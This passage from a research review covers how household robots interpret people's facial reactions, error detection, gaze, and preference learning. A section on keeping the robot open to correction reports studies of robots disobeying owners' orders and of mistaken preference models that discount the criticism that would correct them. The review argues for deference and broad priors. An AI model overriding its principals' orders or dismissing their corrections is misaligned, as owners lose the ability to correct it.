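Expressions can also become smaller instead of rarer. A slight lowering of the brow that meant nothing in the first game may be the person's strongest complaint by the sixth. The robot should then judge each expression against that person's recent range. This is risky because people may frown less whether they have grown happier with the robot or merely grown used to it. The button presses in the Space Invaders data could help to separate these cases, because they show whether people's explicit ratings changed along with their faces.

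### Detecting robot errors from reactions

Much of the research on reactions is about whether the robot has just made a mistake, which is a narrower question than what the person likes. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, a robot arm unpacked one box of pasta correctly and then dropped a second. A small neural network classified the person's facial muscle movements three times a second, and the system raised an alarm when enough of the last 11 classifications indicated an error.

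The researchers trained the system on 19 people, after excluding two who didn't visibly react and two who reacted strongly to almost everything. In tests on people left out of the training, it detected every dropped box, on average about three seconds after the error, but raised 0.61 false alarms per trial. When five new people watched the arm sort pipes and make other kinds of mistakes, it missed about a quarter of the errors and raised 0.40 false alarms per trial. It raised 2 false alarms per trial for the two people who had reacted strongly to almost everything.

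All the false alarms in the two main tests came from reactions to other things the robot had done, such as putting an object in the right place. People also looked relieved when the robot got something right after an earlier mistake. One pair of photographs shows a participant making a similar face when the arm put a pipe in its bin and when it pushed the bin with the pipe. The system had detected real reactions to the robot but misclassified them as reactions to mistakes. The researchers conclude that the system needs context.

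According to Parreira and colleagues, the same group later proposed a framework for "error-aware" robots based on a deeper neural network. Two members, Maia Stiber and Chien-Ming Huang, have also helped organize a series of public competitions called ERR@HRI, in which teams try to detect robot errors in shared recordings. The organizers publish a baseline, a simple system for the teams to beat.

The first competition, *ERR@HRI 2024 Challenge* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024), used recordings of 23 employees talking to a robotic well-being coach at work. The labels separate the robot's mistakes, such as interrupting, from moments when the person seemed uncomfortable although the robot had made no mistake. This keeps some discomfort from being counted as evidence of an error. The baseline detected mistakes with an average F1 of 0.54, compared with about 0.45 for always answering "no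 mistake". But always answering "no mistake" would be right about 83% of the time, compared with 71% for the baseline, because mistakes took up only 17% of the test recordings.

The second competition, described in *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025), used 16 hours of conversations with a social robot or a voice assistant. Teams received some context, including when the robot was speaking and a numerical summary of the words. The paper's baseline still found only 40% of the robot's errors and raised 163 false alarms. If the 20 test sessions were of typical length, they lasted about three hours in total, so there was nearly one false alarm a minute, which is too many for a household robot that apologizes each time.

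The third, *ERR@HRI 3.0 Challenge* (Parreira, Spitale and colleagues, 2026), supplied webcam recordings of people watching videos, most of which showed a robot or a person failing. The baseline had an F1 of 0.89 for videos that showed a failure and 0.11 for videos that didn't. These and the other published scores imply that it correctly classified only about 4 of the 43 test recordings in which the person was watching a video without a failure, and labeled the rest as failures. All three teams that entered valid systems beat the baseline on at least one task.

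| Test | Errors or failures detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Arm dropping a box | All | 0.61 per trial |
| Arm sorting pipes | 73% | 0.40 per trial |
| Conversations, errors as the designers define them | 40% | 163 in about three hours |
| Conversations, errors that made the user interrupt | 29% | 97 in about three hours |
| Webcam recordings of people watching videos | About 92% | About 39 of 43 recordings without a failure |

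The neck-camera study, which pooled failures by robots and people, does not report false alarms separately. Its best system judged 65.8% of the samples correctly for people it hadn't seen, compared with 60.6% for a system using an ordinary webcam. Always answering "no failure" would have been right for about 58% of the recorded frames. Accuracy rose to 84.7% when the researchers trained the system on 5% of a person's own data and tested it on the rest. That might mean each person reacts in their own consistent way. But the researchers picked the 5% at random, so training and test samples could come from the same video, seconds apart. The system may partly have learned what someone's face looked like during a particular clip.

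None of these studies compares the same detector with and without a log of the robot's actions. The false alarms from the robot arm suggest that a log would help, but a robot's log usually records what the robot tried to do, which may differ from what happened. If the arm has dropped a box and its log shows a successful delivery, the robot could dismiss the reaction that should have corrected it. It would be safer to use the log to work out which action the person is reacting to, but not as evidence that the action succeeded.

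### Vision-language models as readers of a scene

Listing every event that might matter in a kitchen is impractical. An alternative is to use a vision-language model, which takes images or video together with text and answers in words. Such a model may recognize boiling milk or a ringing phone without special training.

In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested a vision-language model on recordings from a university café. For five days, a researcher at a corner table secretly steered a wheeled rubbish bin towards people. The team later replayed 30 of these encounters to a program that had to choose between approaching, leaving and waiting for more evidence. A simple detector passed a clip to the model only when it detected a glance or the robot came within 1.2 metres of someone, which reduced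 the number of requests from 487 to 129.

For 108 clips that began with a glance, the model described the person's behaviour correctly 60% of the time, and the program chose a suitable action 73% or 74% of the time, depending on the prompts. One expert, who had also helped label the recordings, judged the results. The researchers did not compare these action choices with a simple rule's.

Deciding whether to approach someone is a different problem from deciding what caused their reaction. Suppose a woman turns away as the robot bin rolls up to her table. The bin should leave whether it annoyed her or a friend called her name, but only in the first case has she shown that she disliked its approach. Several descriptions of a scene can support the same action, which may be why the program could choose well even when the model described the scene badly. Deciding what caused a reaction leaves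 less room for error because the explanation is itself the answer.

The café study suggests a way to use such a model for attribution. The researchers prompted the model to support its reading with observations and the time of each one, and found that asking for times improved accuracy. A kitchen robot could request a timed list of events around a frown and check the entries about itself against its own log. But if the model invented a phone call, the robot couldn't check it against that log, and might dismiss a real complaint as a reaction to the call. This is a real risk, since one of the two prompting methods in the café study produced five invented behaviours.

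A robot would also need to know how far to trust the model. Bu and colleagues ran it five times on each clip and treated disagreement between the runs as a sign of uncertainty. They warn that this measure is not a calibrated probability, so a robot couldn't use it directly in Bayes' rule.

These results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model. Newer models probably read such scenes better, but it is uncertain how well they can tell what a frown was about, because recent tests have concentrated on related skills. Galatolo, Cumbal and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Visual Reasoning for Socially-Aware Robots*, still describe vision-language models as limited in human-robot interaction, and their dataset concerns recognizing people's intentions. The organizers of the 2026 competition mention two benchmarks, one for perceiving people in real time and one for social reasoning, but say that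 such tests mainly measure abilities other than detecting robot errors.

### Finding out what a reaction was really about

To train or test any of these systems, researchers need examples of reactions whose causes they know. The video studies label each reaction by what the person was watching, which takes little effort but counts even a yawn during a robot's fall as a reaction to failure.

Outside coders can watch recordings and judge each moment. For the 2025 competition, two coders first learned how the robots were supposed to behave. They labelled ten sessions separately, discussed their differences until they had resolved them all, and then labelled the rest. Cao and colleagues counted an error from the user's point of view only when the user visibly tried to interrupt and correct the robot. Coders can recognize these attempts fairly reliably but will miss a user who is silently annoyed.

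Coders can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the café study, two experts agreed closely on when the robot had seen enough to decide, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But if two coders see a robot drop a plate and a woman wince, both will probably assume she winced at the drop, even if she had actually bitten her tongue.

People can also label their own reactions. Zhang and colleagues asked participants to watch recordings of themselves and rate each of the robot's moves, either after every photo or after every third one. Those who rated after every third photo found it harder to remember events (3.15 versus 2.08 on a seven-point scale) and to give ratings. Rating after every photo seemed to disrupt the session slightly more, though the difference was just short of statistically significant. The sum of the ratings for single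 moves correlated fairly well with people's overall ratings of each photo session (0.63 to 0.68).

Self-annotation has a clear advantage because outsiders may hold different opinions. Zhang and colleagues cite a study of a simulated mobile robot in which people who had interacted with it judged it differently from people who watched recordings. But people can misremember, and someone who sees herself smiling on the recording may conclude that she must have liked the joke. The participants also rated how well the robot had done, not what had caused each expression, so someone who rated a move as poor could still have been smiling at something else.

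A more direct approach would be to stage the causes by making the robot err in a random half of the trials and, independently, making a phone ring in a random half. Suppose people frown in 40 of 100 trials with a robot error and in 10 of 100 without one. About 30 of the 40 frowns are then due to the error, although nobody can say which 30. Researchers can use these counts to estimate the probabilities that a robot needs for Bayes' rule, without guessing what caused any particular frown.

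## Preferences: using what the user likes to interpret a reaction

A robot can use context to list what a person may be reacting to, and knowing what the person likes can help it choose from the list. If a robot leaves packaging all over the counter and its owner, who hates clutter, frowns just afterwards, the frown is probably about the packaging. If she has never minded clutter, the robot has more reason to look for another cause.

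A robot stores this knowledge in a *preference model*, its current estimate of what the user likes. This is usually a probability distribution over reward functions. The model helps with attribution because it predicts reactions. In the cup example, the robot estimated a probability of 0.2 that its owner disliked the placement. If it estimates a probability of 0.9 that she dislikes the packaging, and the other numbers stay the same, its action explains a grimace much better. The probability that she is reacting to the robot is then 0.89 if she is looking at it and 0.33 if she is looking elsewhere, compared with 0.71 and 0.13 for the cup.

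A preference model can also help the robot work out which of its actions a reaction is about. Suppose it left the packaging and moved a chair within the same three seconds, so timing alone gives each action half the credit for a grimace. If there is only a 0.1 probability that she dislikes having the chair moved, the probability of a grimace is 0.455 when she is reacting to the packaging and 0.095 when she is reacting to the chair. The packaging should then get 83% of the credit.

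### PIE: learning preferences from what people do

A robot could try to learn a person's preferences from her facial expressions, but it would already need to know her preferences to interpret those expressions well. Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead learn preferences from the person's own work on a shared task. Their method, PIE ("preference learning from implicit and explicit feedback"), assumes that the same preferences govern both what a person does and what she wants the robot to do. For example, a cook who likes cheese under the sauce will add the cheese first and want the robot to hand it to her first.

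In their task, the robot fetches pizza ingredients and the person assembles the pizza. Each has a reward function with two parts:

person's reward = goal reward for her action + c · (w · φ_H)

robot's reward = goal reward for its action + c · (w · φ_R)

The robot knows the goal rewards, which score progress towards the finished pizza. φ_H and φ_R describe the features of an action that preferences may concern, such as whether it puts cheese before sauce. The number c sets how much preferences count relative to progress. The robot doesn't know the weights w, but they are the same in both lines, so it can use what it learns about w from the cook's actions to choose its own.

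People don't always choose the best action, so PIE assumes that they choose better actions more often:

P(action) ∝ exp(β · reward of the action).

When β is 0 the person chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always picks the best action. Each time the cook acts, PIE marks her action as accepted and everything else she could have done at that moment as rejected. If she presses the button for acceptable behaviour, PIE marks the robot's action as accepted and its alternatives as rejected. If she presses the other button, PIE swaps the two sets. It then looks for the weights that make all this feedback most likely:

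L(w) = Π [ Σ exp(β · reward) over accepted actions / Σ exp(β · reward) over accepted and rejected actions ].

The product runs over every piece of feedback. PIE uses the cook's reward function and a reliability parameter, β_imp, for her own actions. For button presses, it uses the robot's reward function and a second parameter, β_exp.

In an example with invented rewards, the cook can add cheese, sauce or pepperoni next, and all three advance the pizza equally. If she wants cheese first, adding it is worth 1 more to her than adding either of the others, so she adds the cheese.

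| β_imp | Probability of adding cheese if she wants it first | If she has no preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 3.00 |

At β_imp = 0.1, the robot treats her choice as almost random and learns little from it. At 10, it treats the choice as deliberate. Button presses enter the same product. If β_exp is 1 and she presses "acceptable" when the robot picks up the cheese from the same three ingredients, the press contributes another factor of 1.73. The two pieces of evidence together then favour "cheese first" by about 3 to 1. A complaint when the robot picks up the sauce contributes a factor of only 1.18, because she could have wanted either of the other two ingredients.

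Candon and colleagues first tested PIE on simulated cooks. The weights covered six preferences about the order of ingredients and a limit on how many could be on the shared workspace at once. The researchers ran 100 sessions at each of three values of β, with ten pizzas per session. The simulated cook rated every robot action correctly, though her own cooking could be erratic.

They then recruited 21 people, 16 of them students, to make three pizzas each with a real robot arm. A small tabletop robot spoke to the participants and sometimes reminded them to use two feedback buttons. Each participant chose a preference from a list and talked through hypothetical cases to check that they understood it. The researchers used a practice pizza to estimate how reliable each person's actions and button presses were, and ran the learning afterwards on the recorded data.

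| Feedback used | Error in weights, simulated cooks | Error in weights, real people | Robot actions that would be wrong, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons only | 0.25 | 1.005 | 46.6% |
| The cook's actions only | 0.24 | 0.911 | 33.3% |
| Both | 0.15 | 0.849 | 36.4% |

The error is the distance between the estimated and true weights. The last column shows how often a simulated robot that acts on the estimated weights departs from the best action.

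In simulation, the combination was clearly better than either source alone. With real people, the differences in weight error fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), and the researchers did not compare the three conditions directly. On the more practical measure, the cook's actions alone did slightly better than the combination. Candon and colleagues advise caution, but the results suggest that a robot can learn at least as much from watching someone cook as from her button presses. This is useful because people act far more often than they press buttons. The results don't show that people would enjoy working with the resulting robot more, because it never used what it had learned in front of them.

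The reliability parameters also affected the error. The largest error in the first set of simulations, 0.44, occurred when the robot learned from buttons alone with β_exp set to 0.1, which made it treat a flawless critic as nearly random. In a second set, errors rose when β_imp didn't match how carefully the simulated cook worked, especially when she was erratic and the robot treated her actions as deliberate.

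PIE infers preferences from actions. It doesn't use faces or detect which expressions are feedback, and Candon's dissertation treats facial expressions and physical actions in separate chapters. PIE also assumes that every task action reflects a preference. If the cook adds the pepperoni early because a phone call distracted her, PIE treats that as a preference, and only a low β_imp limits the resulting error. It also assumes that she wants the same things from the robot as from herself, which may be false for someone who is happy to leave her own knives on the counter but doesn't want a robot to do so.

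PIE could supply the preference model for attribution. If a cook always clears one container away before reaching for the next, a robot could infer that she dislikes a crowded counter and use this to interpret her frown when it puts down a third container. Candon and colleagues did not test this use of PIE.

### Why liking is not enough to predict a reaction

People may stop reacting to something a robot does even though they like it as much as before, partly because reactions depend on what people expect as well as what they like.

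MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested this with a virtual dog. Online participants had to teach it to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. In the first two runs, a bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third run, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

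People gave the same step an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. A robot could not have predicted the praise from their preference for the shortest route alone.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage* of an action,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the long-term reward that the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the long-term reward it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is therefore positive when an action is better than what the learner usually does.

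Suppose a robot can leave a dirty plate on the table, put it in the sink or put it in the dishwasher, and these actions have Q-values of 0, 1 and 2. The table below shows the advantage of putting the plate in the sink at different stages of training.

| What the robot usually does | V | Advantage of the sink |
|---|---|---|
| Table 90% of the time, sink 10% | 0.1 | +0.9 |
| Table 50%, sink 50% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
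| Sink 100% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Dishwasher 90%, sink 10% | 1.9 | −0.9 |

The owner's preferences are the same in all four rows, but she praises the sink early on, says nothing once it has become routine, and complains about it after the robot has learned something better.

The advantage explains why feedback on the detour changed sign, but not all of the experiment's results. For a dog that always takes the detour, another detour has an advantage of 0, yet the group with these dogs gave the most negative feedback (though the difference from the group with good dogs was not significant). People probably compare an action both with how they want it done and with how the learner usually does it.

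A person's expectations affect attribution because they change which reactions the robot should predict. Once plates routinely go in the sink, an owner who likes this will probably show no expression, so the robot shouldn't take the disappearance of her smiles as disapproval. If she frowns at a plate in the sink after weeks of plates going in the dishwasher, a robot that knows only that she once praised the sink may conclude that she is frowning at something else. People who have come to expect a mistake may even react when it doesn't happen.

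MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and uses it to change the policy directly:

new policy settings = old settings + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the robot takes action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. Praise therefore makes an action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and silence leaves the policy unchanged. If the feedback equals the advantage, the policy converges to one that no small change would improve.

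TAMER, the earlier method that learns to predict feedback, has trouble when praise fades. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many quick rewards, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for staying, and it began to move forward. The single reward was smaller than TAMER had learned to predict, so it lowered the value of staying below that of moving. COACH avoids this problem because any praise strengthens the action. The robot learned all five behaviours with COACH, each in less than two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. A member of the team did the training, though, so the test doesn't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

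Two later papers develop the method. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) uses the same rule but gives the trainer just over a second to respond, compared with 0.2 seconds for the wheeled robot. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH converges if feedback equals the advantage. The dog experiment suggests that real feedback only roughly meets that condition.

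A trainer can't see the robot's policy and has to estimate it from what the robot does. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviewed 20 studies of people teaching robots and found that these estimates can be badly wrong. In some of the studies, the robot followed a script and learned nothing, but people adjusted their teaching as if it were learning because of its gaze and apparent responsiveness. A robot should therefore compare its action with what its owner has seen it do. If it learns overnight to use the dishwasher, doing so is normal under its policy the next morning but still surprises her. If the robot compared the action with its policy instead, her delighted smile would seem to have some other cause.

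### The circularity problem

If a robot uses its preference model to interpret reactions and uses those reactions to update the model, its reasoning is circular. A mistake in the model can lead the robot to misread the reactions that would have exposed the mistake.

Take the cup example again, but let the robot start out almost sure that its owner is happy with the placement, with a probability of dislike of 0.02 instead of 0.2. She grimaces while looking at the robot. If she is responding to the robot, the probability of a grimace is now

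0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.059,

which is less than the 0.1 for a response to something else. Her face has become evidence against the robot as the cause, and only her gaze points towards it.

| Probability of dislike before the grimace | That she is reacting to the robot | That she dislikes the placement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

If the robot is right about what she likes, one reaction should not easily change its estimate. Otherwise a grimace from a sore tooth could undo months of learning. But if the robot is wrong, it discounts the criticism that would correct it. It could easily be wrong, for instance because it mistook encouraging smiles for approval, or kept counting blank faces as satisfaction after her reactions had faded.

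This objection is weaker than it looks if the robot averages over the possible causes. Each grimace of this kind multiplies the odds of dislike by about 5.2, whatever the starting odds. A robot that starts with a 0.02 probability of dislike reaches 0.10 after one grimace, 0.35 after two and 0.74 after three. It therefore still learns of the dislike, though late, as long as the grimaces are independent evidence.

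A threshold can make the mistake permanent. If the robot discards any reaction with less than a 0.6 probability of being about its work, it discards this grimace, starts from 0.02 again the next evening, and discards every later grimace for the same reason. A robot that started at 0.2 would have learned from the first one.

The robot may also get stuck if it learns about its owner's habits from its own attributions, because each grimace it dismisses makes it more likely to dismiss the next. After dismissing several, it might conclude that she often grimaces at nothing and raise its probability for such grimaces from 0.1 to 0.2. If she then grimaced while looking at the robot, the probability that the grimace was about its work would be only 0.34, and the probability of dislike would rise only to 0.07.

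### Keeping the robot open to correction

One reply is that a robot should notice when nothing in its model explains what a person is doing. Bobu and colleagues estimate this for demonstrations and physical corrections with the confidence parameter introduced earlier. For a demonstration, in which the person guides the robot's arm, they use

P(path | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β · cost of the path under θ),

where θ is a hypothesis about what the person wants. If β is 0, all paths are equally likely under every hypothesis, so the demonstration teaches the robot nothing. When a path looks poor under every hypothesis, low values of β explain it best.

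Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's hypotheses covered efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When the researchers asked people to protect the laptop, the robot inferred the correct hypothesis with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which the robot had no term for, its confidence in every hypothesis was low. But when the arm started from a different position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that people were protecting the laptop. The method also can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a mistaken model of how people behave. Participants asked to keep the cup close to the table lowered it gradually, while the robot's model predicted that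 they would lower it at once, so the robot couldn't clearly infer their goal from single demonstrations. It could do so only by combining all 12.

This approach only partly addresses the circularity. It detects missing hypotheses, but in the cup example the model already includes the correct one, that the owner dislikes the placement, and it explains her grimace well. The robot considers that hypothesis improbable, but its confidence in the model needn't fall. Bobu and colleagues suggest that when confidence is low, the robot could discard the input or stop and ask for clarification. Discarding the input prevents false learning but leaves the robot's existing beliefs unchanged, including any mistakes that asking can correct.

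Their method for live corrections is more useful here because it judges whether a push is relevant from wasted effort alone. It leaves out the robot's current estimate of what the person wants, to make the method fast enough, so the robot never dismisses a push merely because it contradicts that estimate. Gaze can similarly help judge whether a grimace is relevant, since people look at what they are reacting to whether or not the robot predicts that they will dislike it.

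A second reply is to keep the prior broad, for example by never letting the probability of dislike fall below 0.05. With the costs used earlier, asking about the cup becomes worthwhile once that probability passes 0.3. A robot that starts at either 0.05 or 0.02 would ask after two grimaces. The floor makes more difference to a robot that has counted blank faces until its estimate is 0.0004, which without the floor would need five grimaces before it asked. The drawback is that a contented owner's stray grimaces will affect the robot more, and it may sometimes ask her needless questions.

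A model can also be broad in the features it includes. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, using a simulated robot that receives an order at each step, infers its owner's preferences from the orders, and decides whether to obey. If the owner sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is correct, the robot can serve her better by sometimes disobeying. If the model lacks features she cares about, the robot disobeys too often and may do worse than one that always obeys. If the model includes irrelevant features, the robot obeys more often than it would with a correct one, but still does better than a robot that always obeys. This is a good argument for including too many features rather than too few, despite the drawback of rich models mentioned earlier.

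Milli and colleagues also suggest that the robot should defer at first. They consider a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, which has no prior and picks the preferences that best explain the orders. Assuming a limit on how large the preference weights can be, they show that this robot obeys the first order whenever some set of preferences would make that order the best choice. A robot that uses a prior may disobey even the first order because the prior can outweigh the order, which is the simplest form of the circularity problem.

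In simulations, one robot obeyed its first ten orders regardless of its own estimates. For each order, it also checked whether it would have obeyed if it had heard only that one. If it would often have disobeyed, its model was probably missing something, so it kept obeying. This robot did better than an ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

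Deferring to a user's expressions works less well than deferring to orders, because an order is always addressed to the robot, while a grimace may have nothing to do with it. In the original cup example, if the robot ignores gaze, only 37.5% of grimaces are responses to its work. A robot that deferred to its owner's first ten grimaces would probably change its behaviour about six times for no reason. It makes more sense for the robot to defer to explicit feedback and spoken corrections, even when they contradict its model, and to keep averaging over the possible causes of expressions. Deferring only at the start also doesn't help if the owner's tastes change a year later, so the robot would need to repeat the check from time to time.

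Researchers have more recently tried to obtain evidence that is easier to interpret. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026), the user moves objects while the robot's planned motion stays fixed. A push on a robot's arm can change several features at once, but here only the moved object can explain a change in features. The paper builds on Feature Expansive Reward Learning, a method for teaching a robot features it lacks. For example, a person can teach the robot to keep away from a laptop by guiding its arm from above the laptop to somewhere clear of it.

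*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses preferences that a person's demonstrations leave unclear. If someone's movements show no particular concern for a laptop, she may not care about it, or the demonstrations may not have tested whether she does. The robot looks for features with such weak evidence, names them in plain language ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for more demonstrations that take them into account. A household robot could ask about cups in the same way, but only if it recognized that its evidence was weak. If it had counted a hundred blank faces as approval, it would appear to have plenty of evidence and might never ask.

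## Attention: what the person is watching

Repeated blank expressions are evidence of approval only if the person saw what the robot did. If she had her back turned while it put the cups away, the robot can't infer from her calm expression that she approves of how it did so. A robot that learns from reactions, or from their absence, therefore needs to estimate the person's *attention*, meaning what she is currently watching or keeping track of.

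Robots can't observe attention directly, so they usually estimate it from gaze. But where someone is looking, what she is attending to and what she is reacting to can all differ. A cook who hears the robot break a plate behind her may wince while still looking at the onions she is chopping. Another may stare at the robot but sigh because she is working out whether she can pay the rent. A third may be watching the robot closely when she laughs at a joke on the radio.

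Looking away should therefore reduce the estimated probability that the robot caused the expression much more after a quiet action than after a loud one. Someone facing the other way will hear the robot drop a cup but probably won't notice it putting one in the wrong place. People also tend to turn towards a sudden noise, so the cook may be looking at the onions when her face changes and at the robot half a second later. A system that records her gaze only at the start of the wince will miss this turn, which is better evidence of the cause than her initial gaze.

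### From eyes and head to an object

To estimate gaze from a camera image, software typically finds the face, works out which way the head is turned from landmarks such as the nose and the corners of the eyes, and then estimates how the eyes are turned within the head. Let e be the position of the eyes, R the rotation of the head, and v the direction of the eyes relative to the head. The gaze direction is g = Rv, a vector of length 1, and the line of sight starts at e and runs along g. For an object at position o, the angle between the line of sight and the object is

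θ = arccos[ g · (o − e) / ‖o − e‖ ].

The simplest rule picks the object with the smallest angle θ. A more careful rule allows for error in the estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the rule gives each object a weight of exp(−θ²/2σ²), and the robot can use the weights as likelihoods in Bayes' rule.

Suppose the robot has just put a cup on a shelf, 20 centimetres from a clock, and the person's estimated line of sight passes straight through the cup. Assume σ is 5 degrees, which is plausible for an ordinary camera.

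| Person's distance from the shelf | Angle between cup and clock | Likelihood ratio, cup to clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 11.3° | 12.9 |
| 2 m | 5.7° | 1.9 |
| 4 m | 2.9° | 1.2 |

At four metres, gaze hardly helps the robot decide between the cup and the clock. The real decline is probably steeper if the robot's camera is also farther away, because the eyes then cover fewer pixels and σ grows. The robot can still use gaze to distinguish the shelf from the stove at that distance, which may be enough if the only other possible cause of the expression is a pan of milk on the stove.

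When the eyes are too small to measure, a system can estimate gaze from the direction of the head, assuming that the eyes point straight ahead. This works for large turns, but people make small shifts of gaze with their eyes alone, so a cook whose head points at the chopping board may be glancing at the robot.

Obstacles cause two further errors. Hair, a raised mug or steamed-up glasses can hide the person's eyes from the camera. An object can also stand between her and the cup. If it is a glass jar, her gaze angle is about the same for both, and the robot can't tell which she is looking at. If it is an open cupboard door that hides the cup, she can't be reacting to the sight of the cup, even if the angle fits. To check for this, the robot needs a three-dimensional map of the room and has to work out what is visible from her position rather than its own.

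Researchers who work with first-person video, filmed with a head-mounted camera, also study the simpler problem of whether a visible person is looking at the camera. A robot with a camera in its head could use such a detector to tell when someone is looking at it. Even an accurate detector can mislead when looks are rare. Suppose a person looks at the robot 5% of the time, and the detector catches 90% of those moments but also reports a look in 10% of the others. Only 32% of the reported looks would be real. A robot that relies on the detector to recognize feedback could also miss some, because someone who dislikes where it put a cup will probably look at the cup instead of the robot.

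### How infants work out what an outburst is about

When an adult suddenly sounds frightened or delighted among unfamiliar things, an infant has to work out what the emotion is about, as a robot does when a person reacts near it. *Evidence for referential understanding in the emotions domain* (Moses, Baldwin and colleagues, 2001) tested whether infants of 12 and 18 months use the adult's gaze and posture to do this. In a study of 48 infants, an adult had an emotional outburst when a striking new object was present. Whether the infants linked the emotion to the object depended on whether these cues were present. A second study, of 32 infants, found that they actively checked the cues to find out which thing the adult meant. When there were two new objects, they changed their behaviour towards the one the adult had been looking at. An infant who linked the emotion to the most noticeable object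 would have made mistakes, as would a robot that treats every reaction as feedback on its latest action.

Infants also seem to know when they need the information. Vaish, Demir and Baldwin (2011), in *Thirteen- and 18-month-old infants recognize when they need referential information*, found that infants looked more at a speaker naming something when two objects were present than when only one was. When the speaker gave no names, the number of objects made no difference. The study concerned words, not emotions, but a robot could similarly turn its camera to a person's face when two causes fit her reaction about equally well.

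Infants learning to follow gaze make some of the same mistakes as simple gaze software. *Infants’ Understanding of the Link Between Visual Perception and Emotion* (Repacholi, Meltzoff and Olsen, 2008) reviews experiments in which nine-month-olds followed an adult's head turn even when the adult's eyes were closed, while slightly older infants followed it mostly when the eyes were open. Before about 12 months, infants also tend to stop at the first object along the adult's line of sight, even when the adult is looking at something farther away. A robot that measures only head direction will likewise treat a person with closed eyes as looking at something, and one that can't judge depth may choose the first object in line instead of the one the person is watching.

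### EDITH: gaze as a guide to what someone wants

Gaze can also help a robot work out what a person wants it to do next. *EDITH* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has the person wear smart glasses that record her view, the direction of her gaze and her speech, which avoids estimating gaze from across a room. Software marks the point she is looking at on each video frame, adds her words as captions, and passes short clips to a vision-language model. For each request it finds, the model writes an instruction and picks the frame in which she indicates the object most clearly. It sends both to a second model, which controls two robot arms. If a clip contains no request, the first model adds no task.

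Lee and colleagues tested EDITH on three tasks in which words alone were not enough. People pointed at three of six muffins, saying "this muffin" for each, used the same method to have tumblers sorted into baskets, and glanced at the tools they needed while assembling a stand. Four people, two of whom had helped to record the training data, each carried out 12 trials per task. The robot completed every step in 48.6% of trials and 75.9% of steps overall. Systems that used only the words succeeded in fewer than 7% of trials, which is unsurprising, since "this muffin" could mean any of the six. More impressively, EDITH also beat a system that received full descriptions, such as "a strawberry muffin", and that succeeded in 38.9% of trials.

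These figures measure the whole system, including the arms, so they don't show how accurately it read gaze. To separate the sources of failure, Lee and colleagues had a person choose the instructions and frames in place of the first model. This showed that the first model caused more failures than the arms did, mostly by choosing a frame slightly before or after the right moment.

Timing also caused errors in a rival method, which assumed a person meant whatever object she was looking at when she said "this". When people listed several muffins quickly, they often looked at the next muffin before saying the word for the previous one. The same could happen with feedback, since someone who says "not there" after a robot misplaces a cup may already be looking at the shelf where she wants it.

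The viewpoint also mattered. When Lee and colleagues replaced the view from the glasses with the robot's own view, success in the muffin task fell by 41.7 percentage points. The system still detected when people pointed, but it was unclear which muffin they were pointing at, because the finger and the muffin no longer lined up as they did in the view from the glasses. Most household robots will have only their own view unless their owners agree to wear cameras.

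The researchers also had people check text messages between requests. The rival method's success rate fell from 22.9% to 12.5%, but EDITH's did not fall. This suggests a model that considers the whole scene can ignore some irrelevant glances, at least when people also point and speak.

EDITH interprets requests, though, not feedback. When someone glances at a screwdriver and says "give me that", the robot hasn't yet done anything for her to judge. If she frowns at the screwdriver after the robot brings it, a system like EDITH could probably tell that she is looking at the screwdriver. It would still have to work out whether she is frowning because the robot brought the wrong one or because she has just noticed that the tip is worn.

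### What the absence of a reaction means

People will not visibly react to most of what a household robot does. A calm face is weak evidence of approval if the person is watching, as in the cup example, but silence from someone who is absent is no evidence. People also differ in what they bother to respond to, so the same silence can mean different things from different people.

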